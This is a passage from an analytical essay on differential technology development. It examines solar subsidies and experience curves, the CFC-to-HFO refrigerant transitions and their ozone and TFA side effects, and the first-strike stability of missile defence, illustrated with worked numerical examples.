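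Research alone didn't create a mass market, so governments also began to support demand. Japan started a large subsidy programme for household rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000 Germany passed a law requiring grid operators to buy solar electricity at a high price, fixed for twenty years, which consumers paid for through their electricity bills. This gave manufacturers a dependable market. Chinese firms built factories to supply it, with help from local governments and state banks, and China later introduced fixed prices of its own for solar electricity. In 2025 China installed 415 gigawatts (GW) of panels, about 60 per cent of the world total, according to Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, though panels reach their rated power only in strong sun.

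No government planned this whole sequence. German households paid for panels while they were expensive, and much of the benefit went to countries that bought them later.

### The experience curve

In many industries the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output, the total ever made, doubles. This is the experience curve, or Wright's law, after an engineer who noticed it in aircraft production in 1936. For solar panels the fall is about 20 per cent per doubling. As a formula,

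price = starting price × (cumulative output / starting output)^(−b)

where b is about 0.32 for a 20 per cent fall. If a panel costs 100 at the start, it costs 80 after one doubling, 64 after two, 51 after three and 41 after four, when the industry has made 16 times as much. After ten doublings, or about a thousand times the starting output, it costs 11.

How long this takes depends on how fast output grows. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44 per cent a year for 30 years. At that rate output doubles about every 1.9 years, so the curve implies that prices fall 11 per cent a year. The observed long-run fall was close to 10 per cent a year.

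The curve doesn't prove that subsidies caused the fall. Costs might drop by a fixed percentage each year no matter how many panels people buy, in which case German consumers paid for expensive panels without speeding up the decline. When output grows exponentially, the two explanations predict nearly the same prices, and Way and colleagues say that both forecast about equally well. They prefer Wright's law because it fits the intuition that more effort brings more progress. That seems right here, since manufacturers probably wouldn't have built such large factories without customers, but the curve doesn't show how many years the subsidies gained.

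The steepness of the curve also determines what the policy costs. Suppose solar power starts at a price of 100 and competes with a fuel that costs 40. If solar's price falls by 20 per cent per doubling, it matches the fuel's price after a 17-fold increase in cumulative output. If it falls by only 10 per cent, this takes a 415-fold increase, and the total subsidy needed to cover the price difference until then is about 13 times as large. A planner who knew only that solar power was protective couldn't have known which case applied.

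### What the models expected

Climate policy relies heavily on integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year and all were below 6 per cent, but the cost fell by 15 per cent a year. A system that cost 100 in 2010 therefore cost about 20 in 2020, compared with 77 on the average projection and at least 54 on the most optimistic.

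One reason was that modellers added limits by hand. Many models set a floor on the cost of solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. Modellers used such limits because a model that always picks the cheapest option may otherwise switch to solar faster than anyone could build it. But Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the floors, and the limits always pushed the results towards higher solar costs and less solar power.

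Projections of how much solar power people would install were repeatedly too low. Between 2002 and 2010, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published outlooks that put new installations in 2015 at 1 to 5 GW. The actual figure was 50 GW, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Unearthed, the journalism arm of the campaign group Greenpeace. In 2018 the agency's main scenario projected that annual installations would fall to 90 GW by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. The world installed about seven times that much in 2025. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest data, then drew a flat line from there.

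The IEA replies that these scenarios are not forecasts and only show where current policy leads. This is a partial defence, because governments did adopt stronger policies. But the agency also publishes forecasts, and those needed large corrections too. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years*, calculated that the agency's December 2022 forecast for the growth of renewables was 76 per cent higher than its forecast from two years earlier. The agency attributed the latest increase to a wave of new policies.

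More recently, some forecasters have overestimated solar growth instead. In early 2025 the research company BloombergNEF expected the world to install 753 GW in 2026. By October 2026 it expected 584 GW, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), and by the end of November 556 GW. The IEA did better this time. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that in 2025 the IEA forecast almost 600 GW for that year and over 500 GW for 2026, which is close to what has happened.

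### The position in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of the solar capacity added in 2025 range from 605 to 690 GW, depending on the organisation and the edition of its figures. Solar panels supplied over 8 per cent of the world's electricity that year (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026). The think tank Ember found that the increase in solar generation met three-quarters of the growth in electricity demand and that fossil generation fell slightly (PV Tech, *Global solar generation met three-quarters of new power demand in 2025*). Ember also found that renewables as a whole generated slightly more electricity than coal, while the IEA puts coal just ahead (Axios, *Solar power drives a renewables inflection point*, 2026).

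Solar installations are falling in 2026 for the first time in over a decade. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 GW of new capacity, down 14 per cent from its latest figure for 2025. The main cause is a Chinese reform that replaced fixed tariffs with competitive auctions and market prices. New Chinese installations fell by 55 per cent in the first nine months of the year. EFE's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) adds that more than 90 per cent of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money and over 70 have gone bankrupt since 2024.

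The slowdown would probably make prices fall more slowly too. The world had installed 2,960 GW of panels by the end of 2025, so at about 600 GW a year the next doubling will take roughly five years. If the 20 per cent rule still holds, prices will fall by about 4 per cent a year instead of 10. The IEA expects annual installations to start growing again in 2027, but to reach only 632 GW by 2030, about the level of 2025.

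Solar power has affected fossil fuel use in the right direction, but the effect is still modest compared with the problem. According to the IEA report that Kommersant's *МЭА* summarises, world demand for fossil fuels in 2025 would have been 8 per cent higher without the growth of all renewables since 2010. That difference is comparable to India's total energy use, but solar power has mainly met new demand, and people still burn most of what they burned before.

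### Why bad forecasts did so little damage

Burning coal, oil or gas produces carbon dioxide because the fuel contains carbon. The harm therefore comes from a defining feature of the technology, which is one of Sandberg's conditions for judging a direction in advance. It doesn't depend on any forecast of panel prices. Protection was also unlikely to arrive too early to be useful, as it can in the exposure-gap model, because carbon dioxide was already building up when the subsidies began.

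Sandberg's other conditions also helped. Panels improved gradually and spread over decades, so governments could check prices and output every year and adjust. The German tariff paid only for electricity that a panel delivered, so a technology that didn't work would have cost consumers little. The motives for choosing solar could also change without changing the choice. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, says that energy security now drives the growth of renewables more than environmental concern does, according to WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026). The same panels suit a country that wants to import less gas through the Strait of Hormuz or one that wants to emit less carbon dioxide.

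It also helped that the models underestimated how fast prices would fall. A subsidy that looked worthwhile at the projected decline of 2.6 per cent a year was a bargain at the actual decline of 15 per cent. If the models had overestimated the decline by as much, governments could have spent the same money on panels that stayed expensive.

A better forecast would still have been useful, and one was available. In 2010 researchers used the simple experience curve to predict the cost of solar power in 2020, and they came far closer than the IEA or any of the integrated assessment models of the time. A government that believed the models would have expected solar power in 2020 to cost nearly four times what it did, and might reasonably have built coal plants designed to run for forty years. Way and colleagues estimate that a rapid move to clean energy would save many trillions of dollars compared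 with staying with fossil fuels, even before counting climate damage. If that is roughly right, years of delay caused by pessimistic models were expensive. Germany made a different mistake around 2010, when it cut its tariffs more slowly than panel prices fell. Investors rushed to install panels, and consumers had to pay the high tariffs for twenty years.

### Do the harms reverse the direction?

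Solar power has some serious side effects. In *The low‐carbon risk society*, Sovacool (2024) identifies twelve ways in which household solar power reduces one risk while creating or shifting another. Factories use toxic metals such as lead and cadmium. Mining copper and other metals for solar power damages land and can displace communities. Old panels become electronic waste. Researchers have documented forced labour among suppliers of polysilicon, the main raw material, in China's Uyghur region. Installers also fall from roofs. Sovacool cites more than 100 deaths a year among American rooftop solar installers, which seems high because it is close to the toll for all American roofers. Utilities often spread the cost of upgrading the grid over all households, including poorer ones without panels.

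Only harms that add to climate change could reverse solar power's effect on climate risk. Sovacool lists two main ones. Making panels emits greenhouse gases, including some very potent ones used to etch thin-film panels, and households with panels may use more energy or spend their savings on things like flights. He gives no estimate in which these effects outweigh the emissions solar power avoids. For the other technologies he examines, by contrast, he cites research in which electric cars raised total transport emissions in some settings, and in which household energy use rose after insulation and similar improvements. The emissions from making a solar panel come mostly at the start, while the panel can displace fuel for decades.

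The other harms fall largely on miners, factory workers and installers, who may gain little from the panels. These harms count against solar power overall, but they don't change the direction of its effect on the climate. To weigh them, Sovacool recommends criteria that include the probability and severity of each harm, the number of people exposed and whether they are already disadvantaged. In his example, a cancer risk of one in a million means 0.001 expected cases among 1,000 homeowners, but 200 among 200 million citizens. A list of twelve harms therefore isn't enough to conclude that solar power does more harm than good, and Sovacool doesn't draw that conclusion. He leaves out the benefits of panels and the risks of continuing to burn fossil fuels.

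Solar power is probably far less harmful than coal, which also needs mines, produces toxic waste and kills workers, in addition to heating the climate and polluting the air. Some of solar power's harms are also avoidable. Panels can be made without forced labour, and buyers can insist on other suppliers, though perhaps at a higher price.

Grid costs are different because they grow as more solar is installed. BloombergNEF finds that several larger markets are approaching saturation, and operators there have to switch panels off for more hours to avoid overloading the grid. A panel displaces no fuel while it is switched off, so an extra panel in such a market does less good than an earlier one did, unless somebody also pays for storage or new power lines.

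### Choosing the winner afterwards

Solar power may look like a good argument for DTD partly because it succeeded. Sandberg mentions survivorship bias as one possible source of experience curves, since researchers are less likely to study products that failed early. Way and colleagues say that the costs of the great majority of technologies stay roughly constant after adjusting for inflation.

Carbon capture, Sandberg's own example of a safety technology, is the most awkward comparison. It would reduce a coal plant's emissions as clearly as solar power would. Companies have used it commercially for about fifty years, mainly to push more oil out of old wells, and Way and colleagues find that its costs haven't declined at all. The Kemper power station in Mississippi received federal grants to turn coal into gas and capture most of the carbon dioxide. It went billions of dollars over budget,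 and in 2017 its owner gave up on coal and ran the plant on natural gas. Nuclear power has delivered a great deal of low-carbon electricity, but its costs have risen despite long public support. In the 1970s it was growing about as fast as solar power has grown recently, so a planner could not have told from rapid growth alone which of them would become cheap.

A record of falling costs would have been a better guide. Researchers tested the experience curve by making about 6,000 cost forecasts for 50 technologies, each up to 20 years ahead and using only the data available at a past date. The errors were about as large as expected under the method. A funder in 2000 could therefore have had good reason to prefer solar power to carbon capture. The 50 technologies may be unrepresentative, though, because long cost records exist mainly for products that people kept making. The preference would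 also have depended on a forecast of size, because the direction of the two technologies' effects would not have distinguished them. Officials who funded solar research in the 1970s had little cost data of this kind.

They could have spread the money over several protective technologies instead, and accepted that most would disappoint. Whether this pays depends on how much a success is worth. If ten programmes cost 10 each and only one succeeds, the funder gains 400 overall when the success is worth 500, and loses 50 when it is worth 50. She loses less if she can stop early. Stopping early is easier with solar panels, which factories make by the million and whose price anyone can check each year, than with a power station, where it takes many years and billions of dollars to find out whether it works.

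## Refrigerants: a safer substitute with an unseen harm

Sovacool could list twelve harms of household solar power because people had seen them or knew where to look. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that made refrigerators safe enough for a kitchen, had a side effect that nobody identified for more than forty years. Like solar panels, CFCs were a substitute technology, and the case for them in 1930 was, if anything, clearer.

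### Why CFCs looked like a clear gain

A refrigerator cools by letting a fluid evaporate inside the cabinet and condense outside it, so the fluid must boil at a convenient temperature. Early machines used some dangerous fluids, and leaks killed families in their sleep. Ether and ammonia can burn, and sulphur dioxide, common in the first household models, is highly toxic.

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, set out to find a safer refrigerant. According to the magazine Invention & Technology, he and the chemist Albert Henne made compounds of carbon, fluorine and related elements, and tested each one's boiling point, flammability and toxicity. CFC-12, later sold as Freon, did well on all three. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some in front of the American Chemical Society and put out a candle with his breath.

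Midgley was right about the dangers he had tested for. *Siebzig Jahre Sicherheit. Freon-Kältemittel* (1999), a German trade history of Freon, rates plant safety over Freon's seventy years of use as excellent. By 1938 Freon had 15 per cent of the refrigerant market, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. The chemical company DuPont then found that it was also an ideal propellant, and by 1968 people were buying 2.3 billion CFC-powered spray cans a year. Spray cans release all their gas by design, whereas refrigerators keep it sealed in until something breaks. Midgley's tests showed that the gas was safe for people nearby, but they did not cover its effects after it drifted away.

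### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, tens of kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would destroy some of this ozone in four steps.

1. CFCs barely react with anything, barely dissolve in water and don't absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere. Nothing there removes them, so over the years they drift upwards.
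2. In the stratosphere, stronger ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom off the molecule.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O3 → ClO + O2.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O2.

The last step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react with another ozone molecule. One atom may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in an inactive compound such as hydrogen chloride, and further reactions can free the chlorine again.

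The evidence for the first step was that the amount of CFCs in the air roughly matched everything industry had ever made. Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years. If emissions stay constant at E a year and a gas has an average lifetime of L years, then after t years the atmosphere holds

stock = E × L × (1 − e^(−t/L))

If a gas has an average lifetime of 100 years, then after five years of steady emissions the atmosphere holds nearly five years' worth, or about 5 per cent of the hundred years' worth it would eventually hold. If emissions then stop, 61 per cent of that gas is still there 50 years later. The gases also take time to drift up to 25 kilometres and beyond, where most of the damage happens. Molina and Rowland therefore warned that any observed effect on ozone would probably keep getting worse for some time.

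Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone. The two chemists also noted that they had considered only reactions between gases, because almost nothing was known about reactions on particles in the stratosphere, which turned out to be important. In 1985 British scientists reported large springtime losses of ozone over Antarctica, where clouds of icy particles turn inactive chlorine back into active forms. The models of the time had not predicted anything like it. DTD is meant for situations like this, where scientists get the direction of a harm right and its size badly wrong, but it took 44 years for them to identify ozone loss as a possible harm.

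Swiss scientists began continuous ozone measurements at Arosa in 1926, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026), so they were monitoring the ozone layer before CFCs went on sale. The delay came from having no reason to connect the ozone layer with refrigerators, rather than from a lack of interest in ozone.

### Three rounds of replacement

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls ozone-depleting substances, in September 1987. Rowland (1987), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, traces it to the concerns that he and Molina raised thirteen years earlier. Manufacturers first turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain hydrogen and therefore mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. They then turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer because they contain no chlorine, but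 trap heat. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries are now cutting HFCs too, and companies are replacing them with hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which have a reactive double bond and break down within days or weeks.

Chemists compare these gases by two measures. Ozone depletion potential is how much ozone a kilogram of a gas destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11, another early CFC. Global warming potential is how much warming a kilogram causes over 100 years relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The values below for the first three gases come from the Protocol's annexes, and later assessments have changed them somewhat.

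| Gas | Generation | Ozone depletion potential | Global warming potential | Average lifetime in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | CFC | 1.0 | 10,900 | about 100 years |
| HCFC-22 | HCFC | 0.055 | 1,810 | about 12 years |
| HFC-134a | HFC | 0 | 1,430 | about 14 years |
| HFO-1234yf | HFO | 0 | below 1 | about 12 days |

*Increasing and Widespread Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid from Global Emissions of HFO-1234yf* (Hart, Hossaini et al., 2026) estimates that the air conditioner of an average European car holds about 540 grams of refrigerant. If all of it leaked, it would cause as much warming as 5.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide if it were CFC-12, 0.8 tonnes if it were HFC-134a, and at most half a kilogram if it were HFO-1234yf.

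It seems unfair to call HFCs a second mistake of the same kind, as people often do. The climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned in 1975 that CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, so researchers had reason to check their chemical relatives. Kilogram for kilogram, HFC-134a causes less than a seventh of the warming of CFC-12, so the switch helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. HFCs became a problem because the world kept buying more air conditioners.

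### What the newest refrigerants leave behind

HFO-1234yf disappears from the air quickly, but nearly all of it turns into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain washes the TFA out of the air, and it hardly breaks down after that. Chemists class it among the PFAS, or "forever chemicals". Only about 9 per cent of HFC-134a molecules turn into TFA, so a kilogram of the newer HFO-1234yf produces roughly ten times as much.

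*Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid* (Hart, Hossaini and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of atmospheric chemistry to calculate that the TFA deposited each year from HCFCs, HFCs and anaesthetic gases rose from 6,800 tonnes in 2000 to 21,800 tonnes in 2022. A preprint by Hart and colleagues on car air conditioners estimates that HFO-1234yf added 100 tonnes in 2014 and 3,700 tonnes in 2024, with a range of 1,600 to 6,400 tonnes for 2024. Between 86 and 97 per cent of this TFA falls outside the region that emitted the gas.

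In *TFA Generation and Deposition over Europe May Currently See a Greater Influence*, Holland, Adam and colleagues (2026) conclude that HFO-1234yf already produces more of Europe's TFA than HFC-134a does, although the world emits 22 times as much of the older gas. Globally, they estimate that HFO-1234yf produces 26 to 75 per cent as much TFA as HFC-134a. This fits the yields, because HFC-134a has 22 times the emissions but about a tenth of the yield, which gives roughly twice as much TFA.

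How much harm TFA does is much less clear. In June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee unanimously recommended classifying it as toxic to reproduction because of its effects on fetal development, according to the Italian environmental institute ISPRA (2026). Chemistry World's *Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant* adds that the opinion rests on animal studies and now goes to the European Commission. Such a classification is based on what a substance can do at some dose, which may be far higher than the dose people receive. *Trifluoroacetic acid*, a page by the Austrian food safety agency AGES, calculates that a 75-kilogram adult who eats 1.2 kilograms of fruit, vegetables and cereals and drinks two litres of water a day takes in about 100 micrograms of TFA, a tenth of the amount considered safe.

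But a tenfold margin may not last. HVAC&R News' *New studies explore causes and consequences of TFA accumulation* describes a Swiss study in which TFA deposition in central Europe could reach 10 to 20 times its present level by 2050, bringing drinking water close to or above the recommended limits. Experiments also suggest that some HFOs break down partly into HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, which would undo some of their benefit.

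Still, unlike ozone loss, TFA was a possible harm that researchers had identified in advance. They were modelling TFA from HCFCs and HFCs by 1995, and from HFO-1234yf in cars by 2010, before many cars used it. The governments and companies that chose HFOs accepted a possible harm of unknown size to reduce a well-established one. That was probably reasonable, but it required them to compare the sizes of the two harms. The main alternatives also have known harms. Propane and ammonia don't produce TFA, but propane is highly flammable and ammonia is toxic, and Midgley developed CFCs to avoid hazards like these.

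### A harm missing from the list

In 1930 a careful planner would have judged, correctly, that CFCs were almost certain to make refrigeration safer. Suppose she was 99 per cent sure, with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1. By the break-even formula, she should go ahead unless the possible harm is greater than 890. But she would have estimated that harm from fires and poisonings, the known dangers of refrigerants. Her 99 per cent didn't account for ozone loss, and she couldn't have given that a probability because nobody had thought of it.

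The rules for choosing without probabilities would not have helped her either. Dominance, minimax regret and robust decision making all start from a list of situations or a model, and ozone depletion was missing from both. Philosophers treat unlisted outcomes as a separate problem. Sandbrink and colleagues' definition of DTD does not exclude CFCs even in hindsight, since the gases did reduce the specific risk of fire and poisoning.

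So the second premise of the argument for DTD, that people can sometimes tell directions in advance, is true here and still leads to a bad result. People judge the direction for one risk at a time, so a planner also needs some reason to think that the risks she has left out are small. Pearson, who wrote about Midgley as an innovator, defends him by arguing that, given the knowledge of his day, he did not know what his work would do to the climate. The same defence applies to CFCs and ozone. It works less well for Midgley's other famous invention, leaded petrol, because people already knew that lead was poisonous.

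### Persistence, scale and reversibility

A planner who can't name a harm may still notice features that would make almost any harm worse. Persistence is the most promising of these. Midgley's team wanted a stable gas, and a stable gas builds up in the air. A chemist in 1930 could have asked where it would end up, and the lack of an answer would have been a reason to keep measuring it. But the question would not have led to ozone, since nobody knew then that chlorine could destroy ozone over and over. Treating persistence as a warning sign also produces false alarms. Argon, for example, never breaks down and makes up almost 1 per cent of the air, but its presence there is harmless.

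The scale of use would not have been a warning sign in 1930, when the gas was a novelty inside a few sealed machines, but it would have been by the 1960s, when people were emptying billions of cans into the air. If a rule had required a new assessment whenever a chemical's use changed this much, assessors might have found the problem years before 1974, but only if they looked beyond toxicity.

Reversibility is harder to score because manufacturers could stop making CFCs fairly quickly, and did, but nobody could get back the gas already released. Researchers now expect the Antarctic ozone hole to recover in the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), which is more than 80 years after the treaty.

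None of this would have kept CFCs out of refrigerators in 1930, nor should it have, because the alternative refrigerants were killing people in their homes. It might have kept them out of hairspray, where little was at stake and a pump would do. Choosing tests that CFCs are known to fail also involves some hindsight. TFA is a fairer test, because it fails on persistence and reversibility today and nobody yet knows whether it will do serious harm. If regulators restrict it, they may give up a useful refrigerant for nothing, but if they wait for proof of harm, they won't be able to remove the TFA that has already built up.

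### What monitoring and an amendable treaty achieved

One argument for substitution is that every replacement reduced the harm it was meant to reduce. CFCs made refrigerators safer. HCFC-22 does about an eighteenth as much damage to ozone as CFC-12, HFC-134a does none, and HFO-1234yf has less than a thousandth of the warming effect of HFC-134a. Since 1987, each new problem also seems to have been smaller than the last, if the present view of TFA is right. The earlier switch to CFCs created a larger problem than it solved, because ozone loss threatened far more people than leaking refrigerators did.

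The treaty's founders did not have to foresee any of the later problems, because the parties could amend it. The parties agreed to phase out HCFCs in 1992 and to cut HFCs in 2016. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 164 parties have ratified the 2016 amendment. This is close to Collingridge's advice to make decisions that people can correct as they learn.

The benefits have been large. The 2022 scientific assessment of the treaty, quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows Ozone Layer Recovery Effort 'Sets a Precedent'*, estimated that lower emissions of ozone-depleting substances will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by the middle of the century, and that the Kigali Amendment will avoid a further 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100. The first estimate uses as its baseline a scenario the assessment calls extreme, in which these substances increase by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year and so double every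 20 to 23 years. That baseline may be too pessimistic, since the United States had banned most CFC spray cans by 1978, before the treaty. But the estimate covers only warming, and the treaty's main purpose was to prevent the skin cancers, cataracts and crop damage that extra ultraviolet light would have caused.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The size of the hole in a single year can be misleading, though. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 27 million square kilometres, mainly because of unusual weather over the pole. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research,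 estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much of these substances as in 2000. Scientists need long records to distinguish the trend from the effects of weather, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that scientists are losing the ability to keep those records.

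Correction also worked because the damage grew slowly enough to allow the thirteen years that passed between the first warning and the treaty. This was partly luck. Bromine destroys ozone about 50 times as efficiently as chlorine, atom for atom. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen later pointed out that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole could have formed over the whole world in the 1970s, before anybody was prepared.

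## Missile defence: protection whose effect depends on the other side

The effect of a shield against nuclear missiles depends on what other governments think it is for and how they respond, whereas chlorine destroys ozone regardless of what anyone believes. Shields are one of Nielsen's examples for the objection that people can't agree on which technologies are protective. They also violate the exposure-gap model's assumption that nobody responds.

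Since the 1960s, many strategists have argued that missile defences make nuclear war more likely, even though they seem about as defensive as a weapon can be. An interceptor destroys an incoming warhead without killing anyone, and it leaves the other side's unlaunched missiles intact.

### How a shield helps the side that strikes first

A first strike is a surprise attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever weapons survive. Under mutual deterrence, neither side attacks because each expects the other's second strike to do unbearable damage. Strategists call the situation first-strike stable if neither side would gain by attacking first, even when war seems close.

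Suppose countries A and B have 100 missiles each, and A builds a shield that can stop 20. Suppose also that a first strike by A would destroy 80 of B's missiles. The table gives the number of B's missiles that would land on A.

| | No shield | Shield | Shield, and B adds 20 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks first with everything | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| B retaliates after A's first strike | 20 | 0 | 20 |

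The shield does little for A against a full attack, since 80 nuclear weapons would ruin the country about as thoroughly as 100. But if A strikes first, the shield stops all of B's weakened retaliation, which removes A's main reason not to attack. B knows this, so in a crisis it may be tempted to fire its missiles before it loses them. Russia and China accuse the United States and its allies of planning along these lines. Their *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes a first strike followed by the use of defences "to repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike".

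If B builds 20 more missiles, it cancels the shield in both rows. *More on missile defense* (2004), a post on the political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, guesses that the attacker in such a race spends 10 dollars for every 100 the defender spends, because a missile's guidance is simpler than an interceptor's. If a missile costs 10 and the capacity to stop one costs 100, A has spent 2,000 on its shield and B has spent 200 to cancel it. If the shield fails, A is also worse off than before it built the shield, because a full attack would now land 120 missiles.

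B's response costs this little only if its new missiles survive. If A can destroy 80 per cent of B's missiles however many there are, 24 of the 120 survive and only four land. B then needs 200 missiles to land 20, and the extra 100 cost 1,000, which is still half the price of the shield.

### A game in which the effect changes sign

B might also do nothing, depending on its view of A. Suppose A does not intend to strike first. Its shield lowers its payoff by 2 but adds 5 as protection against accidents and small attacks. B can hold at 100 missiles, or it can build more and keep them ready to launch within minutes. Building more lowers B's payoff by 1, and the high alert makes accidental war more likely, which lowers each side's payoff by 6. If B holds and A does strike from behind the shield, B loses 40. B can't observe A's intentions, so it has to guess the probability of such a strike.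 The table gives A's payoff first, then B's expected payoff.

| | B holds | B builds and goes on alert |
|---|---|---|
| A has no shield | 0, 0 | −6, −7 |
| A has a shield, and B puts the chance of a strike at 10 per cent | 3, −4 | −3, −7 |
| A has a shield, and B puts the chance of a strike at 30 per cent | 3, −12 | −3, −7 |

B has no reason to build unless A has a shield. If A has one, B builds when it puts the chance of a strike above 7/40, or 17.5 per cent. The shield and A's intentions can therefore stay the same while the result changes with B's estimate. At 10 per cent B does not build and A gains 3, but at 30 per cent B builds and A loses 3. The shield reduces the expected harm to A by 5 in the first case and increases it by 1 in the second, so in the second case A would be worse off even if the shield were free.

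B also has to consider how well the shield may work in future. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee thought the American system of the time didn't work, but said that prudent Russian and Chinese planners "must hedge against the possibility that it might someday work" (openparliament.ca). Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that an ineffective shield can be dangerous for the same reason. Suppose B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the shield will one day work, and a 50 per cent chance that A would then use it to strike first. B then sees a 20 per cent chance of a first strike, so it builds. If the shield never works, A has lost 2 for the shield and 6 from the added danger, or 8 in total.

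A false alarm in 1983 shows the danger of a high alert. On 26 September a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, recalls how tense that year already was. President Ronald Reagan had announced a missile shield in the spring, and three weeks before the alarm the Soviet military had shot down a civilian airliner. The shield was only a plan and had nothing to do with the fault, but a government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has less time for the kind of judgement Petrov made. Lamb and Grego expect the same problem for a defender that relies on boost-phase interceptors, because these have to hit a missile in the first few minutes of its flight, which leaves time for little except automatic decisions.

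But suppose B could instead put some missiles on submarines, where A can't find them, at a cost of 5 and without going on alert. At 30 per cent, B would prefer this to either of its other choices, and A would keep its gain of 3. A shield therefore increases the danger to its owner only if the other side's response adds to it.

### The treaty of 1972 and the end of it

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued that if the United States built a large missile defence, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to offset it, and both countries would have spent money without becoming safer. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had told the Americans that summer that defence was moral and offence immoral. His government was already building interceptors around Moscow. The United States reacted much as McNamara expected the Soviets to, by putting several separately aimed warheads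 on each missile, partly to overwhelm those interceptors.

Five years later both governments accepted McNamara's reasoning. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also restricted large radars, because they take years to build and would be an early sign that a country was preparing a nationwide defence. According to the preamble, limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and make nuclear war less likely.

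Despite the treaty, both countries added thousands of strategic warheads over the next fifteen years. A response to a defence can also remain after the defence has been ruled out. The Americans kept their multiple warheads even though the treaty had ruled out the large Soviet shield that those warheads were partly meant to defeat.

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) reopened the argument in 1983. In the speech announcing it, he conceded that other countries could see defences combined with offensive weapons as part of an aggressive policy. He later offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him. In 1985 Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's advisers, set a stricter test. A shield had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and expanding it had to cost less than the extra missiles needed to beat it. If a shield passed, the other side would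 have little to gain by building more missiles. The shield in the worked example fails the cost requirement by a factor of ten. SDI never passed the test, and the United States dropped it because of its cost, technical difficulties and a lack of political support, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump*.

SDI's effect on arms control is harder to judge. At Reykjavik in 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that the talks broke down over SDI. SDI may have prevented a bigger deal, but the two leaders still signed a treaty in 1987 eliminating a whole category of missiles, and their countries agreed to large cuts in strategic weapons in 1991.

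The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. President George W. Bush had argued that the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it didn't threaten Russia's security. The United States eventually deployed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Meanwhile, both countries kept reducing their deployed strategic warheads, and the treaty limit fell from 6,000 each to 1,550 under the New START treaty of 2010.

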